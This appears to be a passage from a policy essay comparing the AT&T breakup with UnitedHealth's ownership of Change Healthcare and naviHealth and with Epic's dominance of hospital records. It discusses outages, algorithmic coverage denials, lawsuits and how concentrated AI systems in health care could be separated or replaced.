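The path of a long-distance call made the network easier to split. Each call passed from a local exchange to a long-distance carrier and then to another local exchange, so engineers could define where one company's responsibility ended. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required the local companies to give every carrier connections of equal type, quality and price. They had to start by September 1984 and offer these connections at any exchange, on request, by September 1986. Some old or small exchanges could get an exemption if the cost clearly outweighed the benefit.

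The companies to be split off also existed before the breakup. Illinois Bell and New York Telephone had their own names, staff, accounts and state regulators. Equipment shared with AT&T went to the local company if that company used it more. AT&T had to keep supplying the local companies with research, equipment and support until September 1987. MCI and several others were ready to compete for long-distance customers, although AT&T still had about 77% of long-distance revenue in 1981.

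The settlement also needed continuing court supervision. Greene approved an amended decree in August 1982 and the detailed reorganisation plan a year later, before the split on 1 January 1984 (Congressional Research Service, 1984). He let the local companies keep the Yellow Pages and sell telephones, and he barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years. In *Questions and Answers with Three Major Figures*, Baxter complained that the court had rejected his cleaner solution. Greene supervised the companies until Congress replaced the decree with a new law in 1996.

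An AI system that handled claims for most insurers might lack these advantages. It could have one model, one engineering staff and one set of computers, with no separate regional company like Illinois Bell. A regulator could create some of these advantages in advance by requiring a standard connection between the AI system and hospital records, and by making the owner run each region through a separate company. These requirements would add some cost even when the system worked well, but they would make it much easier to split if problems arose.

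### Prices, patents and mergers after 1984

Long-distance calls became much cheaper after the split, partly because of competition and partly because the FCC cut the access charges that long-distance carriers paid local companies to use their wires. Those charges had helped keep local service cheap. The FCC moved some of the cost to a fixed monthly fee, which began at $1 for households in 1985 and reached $3.50 in 1989, so people who made few long-distance calls could end up paying more. The share of households with a telephone still rose from about 91% in 1983 to 93% in 1990, so the higher fixed charges did not drive people off the network overall.

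The evidence on innovation is stronger. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American inventors' patents in fields where Bell had been active with patents in neighbouring fields where it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until 1982. Over the next eight years, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Most of the increase came from companies that already held patents, which suggests that capable competitors had been waiting for access to the market.

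The local companies had also begun to buy from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American telephone equipment makers rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. Free patents had achieved little in this market after 1956. Watzinger and Schnitzer applied a similar method to Standard Oil and found that oil-related patents rose by about 15% after its break-up.

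Bell's own patenting fell by 24% relative to a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. The number of its most heavily cited patents rose, so the split did not immediately ruin Bell Laboratories. But the data end in 1990, before AT&T spun off most of the laboratory with its equipment business in 1996. The laboratory later shrank a great deal. Patent counts are also a poor measure of the value of basic research, which can take decades to become useful.

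Many of the pieces later merged again. The 1982 decree forbade AT&T to buy back any of the local companies, but in 2005 one of them, by then called SBC, bought AT&T and took its name. SBC had already bought two of the other local companies, and it bought a third in 2006. Two more became part of Verizon, which also bought MCI. By then customers could also make calls through mobile networks and cable companies, so the new AT&T did not recover the old one's monopoly.

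## UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare, one company across insurance, claims and care

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest health insurer in the United States, bought Change Healthcare in October 2022. Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims and payments between health care providers and insurers, so UnitedHealth now carries claims for many of its own competitors. The 1982 settlement did the opposite with AT&T, taking away its local telephone wires so that it could not use them against its long-distance competitors.

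UnitedHealth works at almost every stage of American health care, though it does not control the industry. In February 2024, hackers disabled its subsidiary Change Healthcare for weeks. The outage is the best recent evidence of what happens when an industry loses a system it relies on.

### What UnitedHealth owns

UnitedHealth sells insurance through UnitedHealthcare and most other things, including medical care, through Optum. Optum has about 90,000 employed or affiliated clinicians, and UnitedHealth employs more doctors than any other American company. Optum also manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, deciding which drugs a plan covers and how much pharmacies receive. Change joined Optum's data business, which sells software to hospitals and other insurers.

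The federal agency that runs Medicare supplies 44% of UnitedHealth's revenue, according to the *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by two shareholders. Most of this comes through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to cover older people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare.

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip. The hospital's records software checks her coverage through Change, which learns where she is and who insures her. After the operation, her surgeon wants to send her to a nursing facility to recover. An Optum subsidiary called naviHealth reviews the request and estimates how many days she will need. The facility sends its bill through Change, which checks it for errors and passes it to UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare decides what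 to pay, and Optum's drug business decides whether her plan covers her painkillers. If her family doctor works for Optum, UnitedHealthcare pays its sister company for her check-ups. The diagnoses the doctor records can also raise UnitedHealthcare's income, because Medicare pays insurers more for sicker members.

Her neighbour has a plan from Humana, a competitor that has also used naviHealth since 2017. The neighbour's claims may pass through Change as well. UnitedHealth can therefore see the neighbour's treatment and help decide on it, even though the neighbour chose a different insurer.

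### The merger trial and the promised firewalls

UnitedHealth announced in January 2021 that it would buy Change Healthcare for $13 billion, including about $5 billion of Change's debt. The Justice Department, Minnesota and New York sued to block the purchase in February 2022. They objected partly because both companies sold claims-editing software, which checks bills against an insurer's rules, and together they would have had nearly the whole market.

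The other objection was that Change's data would let UnitedHealth see into the plans of 38 of the 40 largest health insurers. With enough claims, an analyst can work out which treatments a competitor pays for freely and which it is strict about. If UnitedHealthcare could copy a competitor's good idea within months, the competitor would have less reason to develop one.

UnitedHealth answered that it had firewalls, meaning rules and technical barriers that keep one part of the company from seeing another part's data. Judge Carl Nichols ruled for the company on 19 September 2022, after a two-week trial. He required the sale of Change's claims-editing business, which dealt with the first objection. On the second, he accepted the executives' testimony about the firewalls and found that UnitedHealth had more to gain from protecting its customers' data than from misusing it. Optum earns a lot of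 money from other insurers, who could leave if they caught it passing their data to UnitedHealthcare. The argument is sensible, but it holds only if those insurers can detect misuse and are able to leave.

The government appealed in November 2022 and dropped the appeal the following March, so no higher court ever reviewed the ruling.

The shareholders now allege that the technical firewalls did not exist. They say that a system holding all of Optum's commercial contracts, including prices, did not restrict access by job until January 2024. In March 2022 an employee allegedly called the protection "worthless", because it relied on staff signing a promise not to look at things they shouldn't. The government's lawyers had told the judge some of this, describing "repeated failures" in how the company handled data. *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (Potter, 2026) says that the shareholders have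 moved away from the firewall claim, but their August 2026 filing still makes it at length.

The most specific allegation is that UnitedHealthcare employees once copied competitors' data into their own case-tracking system. That would be a serious breach, but it doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare changed a price or coverage rule because of the data. Outsiders would have struggled to find out if it had. Google's search remedy includes a technical committee to monitor the company, but UnitedHealth mostly policed its own firewalls.

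### The attack of February 2024

Hackers used a stolen login to enter Change's network through a server that lacked multi-factor authentication. They spent about nine days inside before they encrypted much of the system on 21 February 2024. UnitedHealth disconnected Change to contain the attack and paid a $22 million ransom.

Change handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three American patient records. The American Hospital Association, in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, describes it as the main source of more than 100 functions that the health system needs to operate. After the cyberattack, many pharmacies could not check whether a customer had insurance. Hospitals and doctors could not send bills, so they treated patients without knowing when they would be paid.

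In March 2024 the association surveyed all American hospitals and got answers from nearly 1,000. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) reports that 94% of them had suffered financially and 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care, for example by delaying insurers' approval of treatment. Of the 82% with cash-flow problems, more than a third said the attack had affected over half of their revenue. The association had criticised the merger, and hospitals in trouble were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares may be somewhat lower. But hundreds of hospitals had trouble even if all those that didn't reply were unaffected.

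Switching clearinghouses was difficult or very difficult for 67% of the hospitals, and this figure matters most for reversibility. A hospital that switches has to connect its billing software to the new company and register again with each insurer. During the outage, the staff who would have done this were often busy sending claims by hand. Most hospitals found a workaround, but 81% called theirs only somewhat successful.

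Hospitals with enough cash to survive the first month could replace Change, however. Competitors such as Availity took on many of its customers within weeks, and the disruption cost UnitedHealth's data business about $867 million in revenue that year. Two months after the attack, UnitedHealth had restored only about 80% of Change's systems, and many hospitals expected to need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change was fully working.

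The emergency money came mainly from UnitedHealth, which lent providers about $9 billion without interest. Medicare advanced them over $3 billion more. For a while, thousands of doctors owed money to the company whose system failure had cut off their income, and which was often also their insurer or competitor. In Oregon, regulators let Optum skip the usual review when it bought the Corvallis Clinic, a large doctors' practice. The clinic was running out of cash, reportedly in part because of the outage.

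By August 2025, the official count of people whose data the hackers had exposed was 192.7 million, more than half the US population. UnitedHealth put its direct costs from the attack at about $2.2 billion.

An authority that wanted to switch off an AI system used by most insurers should expect at least this much disruption. A clearinghouse mostly passes on messages, so another one can take over once it has the connections. Replacing a system that decides claims would also require another system that could make those decisions, or enough trained people to make them. However, an authority could give a year's notice, while the hackers gave none.

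### Did UnitedHealth rush the merger to make it permanent?

Two UnitedHealth shareholders, the Swedish asset manager Länsförsäkringar and Rhode Island's public pension fund, are suing the company's current and former leaders on its behalf. In August 2026 they added an allegation from an unnamed witness who was Change's director of risk management until March 2023. The witness said UnitedHealth combined with Change quickly so that separation would be "too late and nearly impossible" if the government's appeal succeeded. The witness also believes that the haste caused the attack.

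UnitedHealth declined to comment on the allegations, according to Claims Journal (2026), and no court has tested them. A director of risk management would know how fast the integration went but might only have guessed at the reason. Companies usually hurry integration so that the savings start sooner.

A second witness, who ran Change's login security until December 2022, partly undercuts the claim about the attack. This witness believes the hackers entered through older businesses that Change had bought from McKesson, and says those businesses had long lacked a second login check. If so, the weakness existed before UnitedHealth bought Change. But the witness also says that UnitedHealth's leaders knew about the risks and accepted them.

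A separate lawsuit led by California's public pension fund, CalPERS, accuses UnitedHealth of deceiving investors. A judge has allowed a reduced version to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Rules UnitedHealth Must Face Shareholder Suit by CalPERS* (2026). The case may produce sworn testimony about the firewalls.

Even if the witness is wrong about UnitedHealth's motive, any buyer that faces an appeal has the same incentive. A fairly simple remedy is for a court to order the buyer to run the acquired company separately until the appeal is over, which costs the buyer some months of savings. Such an order would matter more for AI, because an owner could train one model on both companies' claims in weeks, while merging their payrolls and computer networks takes years. Nobody could then cleanly remove one company's data from the model, so a court that reversed the merger would probably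 have to order the owner to train a new one.

### nH Predict and care after hospital

Patients who have had a stroke or a broken hip often need weeks of care in a nursing facility. Medicare Advantage insurers usually require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve the care before they will pay for it. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare began moving this work to naviHealth, which Optum had bought the year before.

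naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict. It compares a patient with similar past patients, taking account of things like mobility and cognition, and estimates how much care the patient will need. In one case from 2019, before Optum owned naviHealth, the projection was 16.6 days, and naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day, according to the patient's lawyer. The case appears in the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, who obtained internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

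The staff calculated how often UnitedHealthcare initially denied requests for prior authorisation:

| Type of care | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold, but the overall rate barely changed because these facilities account for a small share of all requests. Insurers had to publish only the overall rate, so a regulator relying on public data would have missed the increase.

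The figures do not prove that nH Predict caused the rise, because UnitedHealthcare was testing other kinds of automation at the same time. One model increased denials in testing because, according to the minutes of a company meeting, it found evidence that reviewers had overlooked. If that is right, some of the extra denials were correct. Denials can evidently also rise without a new algorithm. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which a senior doctor taught reviewers how to assess such requests.

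A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum unit told Becker's that doctors, "not AI", make coverage decisions, and that nH Predict helps families and carers plan a recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and former employees said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. Both accounts could be true, because a doctor may sign every denial and still have little freedom to disagree with the projection. Korinek and Vipra give a similar example of nurses who face penalties for wrongly overruling an algorithm.

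The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published more recent figures, based on 19 large insurers' decisions in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing facilities, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

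Across all the insurers, patients appealed only 18% of these denials. If the same share applies to naviHealth, patients appealed about 25 of the 140 denials it issued per 1,000 requests, and insurers reversed about 24. The other 115 went unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But a 97% reversal rate is very hard to explain if the first reviews were careful.

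Denial rates are much higher for more expensive care. MedCity News (2026) reports that UnitedHealth denied 71% of requests for long-term hospitals and 66% for rehabilitation hospitals, compared with 42% and 41% at insurers outside the three largest. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, insurers say they scrutinize such care closely because it is expensive, varies a lot in quality, and comes from companies that also want to make a profit.

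The inspector general's most important finding for market power is that naviHealth processed half of all requests for nursing facilities. UnitedHealth had about 29% of Medicare Advantage members in 2024, which would add about 840 points to the concentration index. If shares are instead measured by who processes the requests, naviHealth's half alone adds 2,500 points, well above the 1,800-point line for a highly concentrated market. This is a real example of how counting decision-makers can show more concentration than counting companies, though the difference may be smaller than it looks because each insurer can give naviHealth its own instructions and hears the appeals itself. The shareholders' complaint treats naviHealth and its algorithm, nH Predict, as the same thing, whereas the inspector general describes naviHealth only as a contractor and does not measure what the algorithm contributed.

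### The nH Predict lawsuit

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over the nH Predict algorithm in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of their seven claims. The remaining two depend largely on the wording of the insurance documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, the families say that UnitedHealth forced its staff to follow the algorithm precisely. UnitedHealth replies that doctors made the decisions.

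In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its documents about nH Predict, including records of how it assessed and paid its reviewers, but refused to make it disclose the source code. This seems reasonable, since the pay records should show whether reviewers could safely disagree with the algorithm, and the code could not show that. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denies the main allegations and argues that the families cannot represent other patients.

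The families had proposed to be ready for trial by September 2027, but at a hearing on 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge extended their deadline for naming experts and asked both sides to propose other new dates, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Even on the original timetable, a trial would have begun nearly four years after the families sued. A patient who needs a nursing facility this week cannot wait for the result, and insurers might respond to a ruling about a contract's wording simply by changing the wording.

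### Political influence and its limits

UnitedHealth has the means and the motive for political influence that Zingales describes. According to the shareholders, its board oversaw a multi-year programme of lobbying, visits to Congress and company-funded research to defend practices that federal authorities were investigating. UnitedHealth also sued *The Guardian* over reports that it had paid nursing homes bonuses for sending fewer residents to hospital. A judge dismissed the case in 2026 and found the reporting "substantially true".

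The government also depends on the company. Medicare could not quickly find other insurers for millions of UnitedHealthcare members, so a threat to exclude the company from the programme would not be very credible.

But it is hard to say that UnitedHealth has captured the government, because it has not got its way on some very expensive questions. When Medicare changed its formula for paying insurers, the industry lobbied heavily, and Medicare phased the change in over three years but did not drop it. UnitedHealth put its own cost at about $11 billion. The Justice Department has opened criminal and civil investigations into the company's Medicare billing, although not all of the government's claims have held up. In one older civil case, a court-appointed expert recommended a ruling in the company's favour. After the hack, senators and representatives from both parties attacked the company,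 and one Republican, Buddy Carter, said it "needs to be busted up".

States have also acted against UnitedHealth. In October 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating whether the company unlawfully prevents patients from getting care (Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). Massachusetts has sued a UnitedHealth subsidiary, accusing it of fraudulently taking more than $100 million from the state's health programme for people on low incomes. States can punish a national company, but they struggle to change how it works elsewhere. California, Massachusetts and New York penalised UnitedHealth for using an algorithm to limit mental health coverage, but ProPublica reported in 2024 that the company was still using it in other states.

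### Amedisys and the bills to separate insurers from providers

The Justice Department challenged UnitedHealth again when UnitedHealth tried to buy Amedisys, which provides nursing and end-of-life care in people's homes, for $3.3 billion. UnitedHealth had already bought one of Amedisys's main competitors, LHC Group, in 2023. The department and four states sued in November 2024 and settled in August 2025, allowing UnitedHealth to complete the purchase if it sold at least 164 local offices in 19 states.

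The settlement dealt with places where the two home-care companies competed, but it did not address UnitedHealth's position as an insurer. When naviHealth refuses a patient a nursing facility, the usual alternative is care at home, which UnitedHealth now sells on a large scale. In naviHealth's first full year of managing such care for UnitedHealthcare, the insurer handled more than four times as many home-care requests as in the year before. The insurer told Senate staff that the increase had other causes, including new rules requiring approval for more home visits and patients' preference for staying at home after the pandemic. UnitedHealth bought LHC only after that year, so the increase cannot have been a way to send patients to a sister company, but UnitedHealth now has an incentive to send them there.

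Some members of Congress want to remove such incentives by law. In December 2024 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed making owners of insurers and drug-benefit managers sell their pharmacies within three years. In February 2026 they introduced a broader bill, the Break Up Big Medicine Act, which would stop one company from owning both an insurer and doctors' practices. Unlike the Sherman Act, these bills would apply without proof of misconduct, as did the old American ban on merging banks with insurers.

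The bills partly address a weakness in an earlier reform. Since the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers have had to spend at least 80 or 85% of premiums on care, depending on the type of plan, or return the difference. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion and has to spend $850 million. If the care costs $800 million, it must pay back $50 million. But if its parent company also owns the clinics, the insurer can pay them $50 million more for the same care. It then meets the requirement, and the parent keeps the $50 million as profit. The shareholders allege that UnitedHealth did this, and STAT reported in 2024 that the company paid its own practices more than others. Higher pay could also reflect better doctors, so the payments alone don't prove the allegation.

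### The case for keeping the parts together

A doctor who charges for each visit earns more when patients need more treatment. If an insurer instead pays a clinic a fixed amount per patient, the clinic gains by keeping people out of hospital, and the insurer's data can help the clinic spot who is getting worse. The coordination multiplier, in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, could be high. Common ownership can also lower the price of care. A separate clinic and insurer each add a profit margin, while a single owner can earn more by adding only one, because the lower price sells more policies.

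A fixed payment also rewards a clinic for withholding care that the patient needs, and an outsider cannot easily tell when this happens. Any savings have not yet reached taxpayers. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimates that the government pays more for people in Medicare Advantage than it would have paid for them in traditional Medicare. Members get some of the money back as extra benefits, such as dental care.

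If Congress did order a separation, the easiest split would be between UnitedHealthcare and Optum. Like the local Bell companies, they already have separate names and managers, and Optum has many outside customers. The split would still be difficult because, according to the shareholders, the two companies share a customer database with more than 100 systems, in which the labels separating their records sometimes failed.

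An independent Optum would no longer have an insurer of its own to favour. But unless the law also split Optum, it would still own Change and naviHealth, and hospitals would find it just as hard to switch clearinghouses during the next outage.

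## Epic, the records system in many American hospitals

A hospital can replace its clearinghouse within weeks or months, as many did after the attack on Change Healthcare, but replacing its electronic health record system usually takes years. Epic Systems, a private company in Verona, Wisconsin, is the largest American supplier of these systems. Its software sits between the doctor and almost every other program that needs the patient's data, including AI, though Epic doesn't run hospitals or sell insurance.

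When a man arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia, a nurse enters his temperature in the record system. The doctor uses the same system to read his history, order an X-ray and an antibiotic, and write a note. The software checks the antibiotic against his allergies and sends the order to the pharmacy. Later it helps staff find him a bed, books his follow-up appointment and turns the notes and orders into a bill. When a hospital changes systems, all these steps change at once, often overnight. Hospitals usually book fewer patients for the first few weeks because everyone works more slowly.

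### Epic's share of hospitals and beds

At the end of 2025, Epic had 43.7% of American acute care hospitals and 56.9% of their beds, according to data from the research company KLAS in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. A year earlier, it had 42.3% of hospitals and 54.9% of beds (HIT Consultant, 2025). The 2025 shares imply that the average hospital with Epic has about 70% more beds than the average hospital without it.

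Epic's share of beds is a better guide than its share of hospitals to how many patients a fault in its software could affect. Based on vendors' shares of hospitals, the concentration index for the whole market is about 2,700, which is considered highly concentrated. But Epic is still far from controlling the industry. If its share of beds kept growing by two percentage points a year, it would not reach 80% until about 2037.

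Epic gained 77 hospitals in 2025 and lost one customer, in a slow year for the market. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* (2026) counts 164 hospitals covered by purchase decisions that year, down from 272 in 2024. Only two large hospital groups chose a system for all their hospitals, and both chose Epic. Epic's main competitor, Oracle Health, lost a net 56 hospitals, though KLAS may have missed some of Oracle's new contracts because Oracle declined to list them.

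Hospital leaders told KLAS that they chose Epic for its strong software, its support and the chance to standardise their work. Winning customers this way is lawful under section 2 of the Sherman Act. The leaders also wanted to exchange data easily with other hospitals in their region. This is a network effect, because each hospital that joins gives its neighbours another reason to join. Small hospitals can join through a programme called Community Connect, which lets a larger Epic customer extend its own system to them. This spares them the cost of a separate installation, but they depend on that customer as well as on Epic.

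### What a change of system costs

The Mayo Clinic chose Epic in January 2015 to replace three older record systems. Its first sites switched in July 2017 and its last in October 2018, nearly four years after the decision. Mayo reportedly spent about $1.5 billion on the project.

Under the switching rule with a 10% discount rate, a change that costs $1.5 billion is worthwhile only if it brings a permanent gain of more than $150 million a year, a little over 1% of Mayo's 2018 revenue. If the new system lasts only 15 years, the gain has to be about $197 million a year. If leaving Epic cost Mayo as much as joining did, Epic could charge Mayo up to $150 million a year more than an equally good competitor before Mayo would gain by leaving.

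This figure is probably too high, because Mayo would have had to spend some of the money on its old systems anyway, and it was also merging three systems into one. Epic also has a reason not to exploit its existing customers, since hospitals choosing a system ask those customers about Epic. That restraint will weaken as Epic runs out of large hospital groups to win over.

For now, switching costs protect Epic's competitors too. According to HIT Consultant, the cost and staff needed for installation are the main barrier to large hospital groups moving to Epic. Among the Oracle customers KLAS sampled, 35% either said they might leave or were locked in, saying they "want to leave but can't".

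### How the record system controls other software

Suppose a small company builds an AI that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, earlier than doctors do. The program has to read each patient's test results and temperature as staff record them. Its warning should appear on the screen the doctor already has open, and ideally the doctor could order treatment from the warning itself. In a hospital that uses Epic, this all requires connections to Epic's software. The hospital chooses which products to buy, but Epic builds the connections and sets many of the technical conditions for using them. If the company can read the data but can't put its warning on the doctor's main screen, many doctors in a busy emergency department won't open a separate program to check for it.

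Epic's own products don't have this problem, which can help even a weak product spread. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on nearly 28,000 patients at their hospital. The model missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the model. Hospitals had presumably adopted it partly because it came with the record system, and an outside company would have struggled to sell a model with the same results to so many of them.

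Many hospitals now look to Epic first when they buy AI. Pennic (2026), in *Redesign Health Study*, reports that 71% of 112 health system executives described their purchasing as "Epic-first". Redesign Health starts health technology companies, so it has an interest in the subject, and the sample is small. But Epic's behaviour fits the result. In August 2025 the company announced an AI tool that listens to a visit and writes the notes, when many hospitals already rented one from another company. HealthLeaders' *Epic's Grand AI Gamble* described the announcement as partly an attempt to get hospitals to drop those contracts.

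### What Epic's AI tools decide

More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI, according to Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026), though a hospital that has turned on only one feature could count as a user. Most of the tools prepare work for a person to approve. The table draws on Epic's account and on Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

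| Tool | What it does | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Summarises records, drafts notes and queues orders | The clinician reviews the drafts and orders |
| Penny | Helps with billing codes, requests for insurers' approval and appeals | Staff, but Epic plans to let Penny complete coding and submit appeals within limits each hospital sets |
| Emmie | Answers patients' questions and prepares them for visits | Emmie replies to patients directly, but the clinician runs the visit |
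| Curiosity | Predicts outcomes such as stroke or a return to hospital | The clinician, once Epic releases the tool in March 2027 |

Epic therefore makes very few medical decisions today, even though its software covers more than half of hospital beds. This could change without any new contract if clinicians stopped checking the drafts. At Summit Health, a group of clinics, staff accept 92% of Penny's answers on medication approval forms without edits. The answers may be good, and a form is much less risky than a prescription. But the acceptance rate would also be high if staff had stopped reading the answers, so a hospital should occasionally insert a wrong draft to see whether anyone catches it.

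Epic is also extending its software to decisions about staff and money. It has begun releasing a module that schedules clinicians, and plans others for accounting, supplies and payroll. Its Agent Factory platform lets hospitals build AI agents that act across these tasks, and Epic expects to make it widely available in 2027. Four hospital groups can already check an insurer's approval rules from inside Epic, through connections built with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and a smaller insurer. A hospital that used all of this would have far more to replace than Mayo did.

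Some of the tools run on other companies' models. Microsoft announced in 2023 that Epic was building on its Azure OpenAI Service, and Epic's web page on AI names GPT-4 as one of the models the company uses. GPT-4 is now old, so Epic has probably moved to newer models for most tasks. If so, most doctors would not have noticed, which suggests Epic can replace a model supplier much more easily than a hospital can replace Epic.

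Epic itself trains Curiosity on Cosmos, a database of patient records that its customers contribute without names. Cosmos covers over 320 million patients and 23 billion visits and other encounters. In a Yale study of 3,000 patients who had gone to an emergency department with abdominal pain, Curiosity predicted later hospital admissions better than a conventional model. Medicine is one of the fields where user data still matters, so a competitor would need records on a similar scale. Most of the large hospitals that could supply them are Epic's customers.

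### Particle Health's lawsuit

Insurers sometimes need thousands of medical records at once, for instance to find patients who have missed a check-up. In 2021 Epic launched the first American platform for retrieving and analysing records in bulk for insurers. Particle Health, a start-up, entered the same business in 2023 and sued Epic in September 2024, accusing it of using its control of hospital records to keep competitors out.

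Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) sets out Particle's allegations, which she had to treat as true at that stage of the case. In March 2024 Epic complained to Carequality, which sets rules for exchanging records, that some of Particle's customers had falsely said they needed records to treat patients. Epic also stopped answering requests from 34 of Particle's customers, about a fifth of the total, and allegedly told them it would restore their access only if they left Particle. One of them, the analytics company XCures, moved to another supplier that June and got its access back shortly afterwards. Epic also often took over a month to approve new Particle customers, which used to take less than two days.

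In October 2024, Carequality ruled partly for each side. It found that two of the three customers Epic had named did not need the records for treatment, suspended those two for a year, and let the third continue under conditions. It rejected Epic's claim that Particle had hidden who was asking for records, but put Particle on a six-month corrective plan. Epic's concern about privacy was therefore partly justified. Misuse by two customers does not by itself justify cutting off 34, though Epic may have had reasons to suspect others.

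In September 2025 Buchwald dismissed five of Particle's nine claims, as Healthcare Dive reported. The monopolisation claims survived, as did a claim that Epic had interfered with Particle's contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). Buchwald limited the first round of evidence to whether platforms for insurers are a separate market. An industry analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* said the case could collapse if they aren't. Within two weeks the companies were disputing what evidence her order covered.

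### Texas, the FTC and Epic's defence

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Epic in state court on 10 December 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge* (2025) describes the state's theory as "Control the Data, Control the Market". Texas alleges that Epic uses fees and restrictions to keep hospitals from buying competitors' products, and that its default settings unlawfully limit parents' access to their children's records.

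Texas, which is suing Epic, says that over 325 million patients have records in Epic, or roughly 90% of the US population. This figure overstates Epic's dominance because it includes patients even if only one of several clinics they have visited uses Epic. In January 2026 Epic denied all the claims and said it would ask the court to dismiss the case, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit*. The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

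The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is reportedly investigating Epic too. *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026), a Reuters report of 14 August, cites two unnamed people who said the commission had demanded information from other health technology companies about how Epic grants or withholds access to data. The FTC declined to comment. An investigation does not mean the FTC is accusing Epic of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit, as the FTC's inquiry into Google's search business did in 2013.

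Epic replies that its customers control access to their patients' records and that its software works well with other systems. PYMNTS's *Texas Sues Epic Systems, Accusing Health-Tech Giant of Anticompetitive Data Practices* (2025) reports that Epic's customers exchange records 725 million times a month, more than half of them with hospitals and clinics that use other software. This is good evidence that records are shared for ordinary treatment, and a doctor using Oracle's software can often see what an Epic hospital recorded last year. It is much weaker evidence about the conduct alleged in the lawsuits, which concern companies that want to compete with Epic's own products, because Epic could answer every request from another hospital and still be slow to connect a start-up.

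### The federal ban on information blocking

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The ban covers practices that are likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. It exempts practices required by other laws and has further exceptions, including for protecting privacy and security and for charging reasonable fees. A software developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a hospital can lose some Medicare payments.

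The provision most useful to a hospital that wants to leave is in the related rules for certifying record systems, which gave developers until the end of 2023 to offer a way to export all of a hospital's patient records. The exception for reasonable fees does not cover charging for that export when the hospital is changing supplier. But each developer may use its own format, so the new supplier still has to convert the records. Most of the cost of Mayo's project also came from work that an export does not remove, such as training staff and reconnecting hundreds of other programs. The obstacle that the ban removes is therefore probably fairly small.

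The ban helps more when a competitor wants to connect. Certified systems must let other software read patient data through a standard interface, but they don't have to let it write orders or notes through the same interface. A competing AI could therefore read the record and still be unable to do much of what Art does. The ban's exceptions are also open to dispute. Epic had a real privacy concern about some of Particle's customers, and also a commercial reason to respond as harshly as possible.

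A competitor cannot sue under the Cures Act, but it may have a claim under state law. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped PointClickCare, which supplies record systems to nursing homes, from blocking a competitor's automated access. The competitor had sued for unfair competition under Maryland law and cited the federal ban to show that the blocking was unfair. Federal enforcement has been much slower. When the health department promised a crackdown in September 2025, nearly nine years after Congress passed the act, it had not announced a penalty against any developer.

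### Evidence of political influence

The clearest example of Epic's political activity is its opposition to the rule that put this ban into effect. In January 2020 Epic's founder and chief executive, Judy Faulkner, emailed the heads of hospitals that used its software and asked them to sign a letter opposing the draft. About 60 hospital groups signed. Epic argued that patients' apps could misuse the data, including details about relatives who had never agreed to share them. The government still issued the rule that March.

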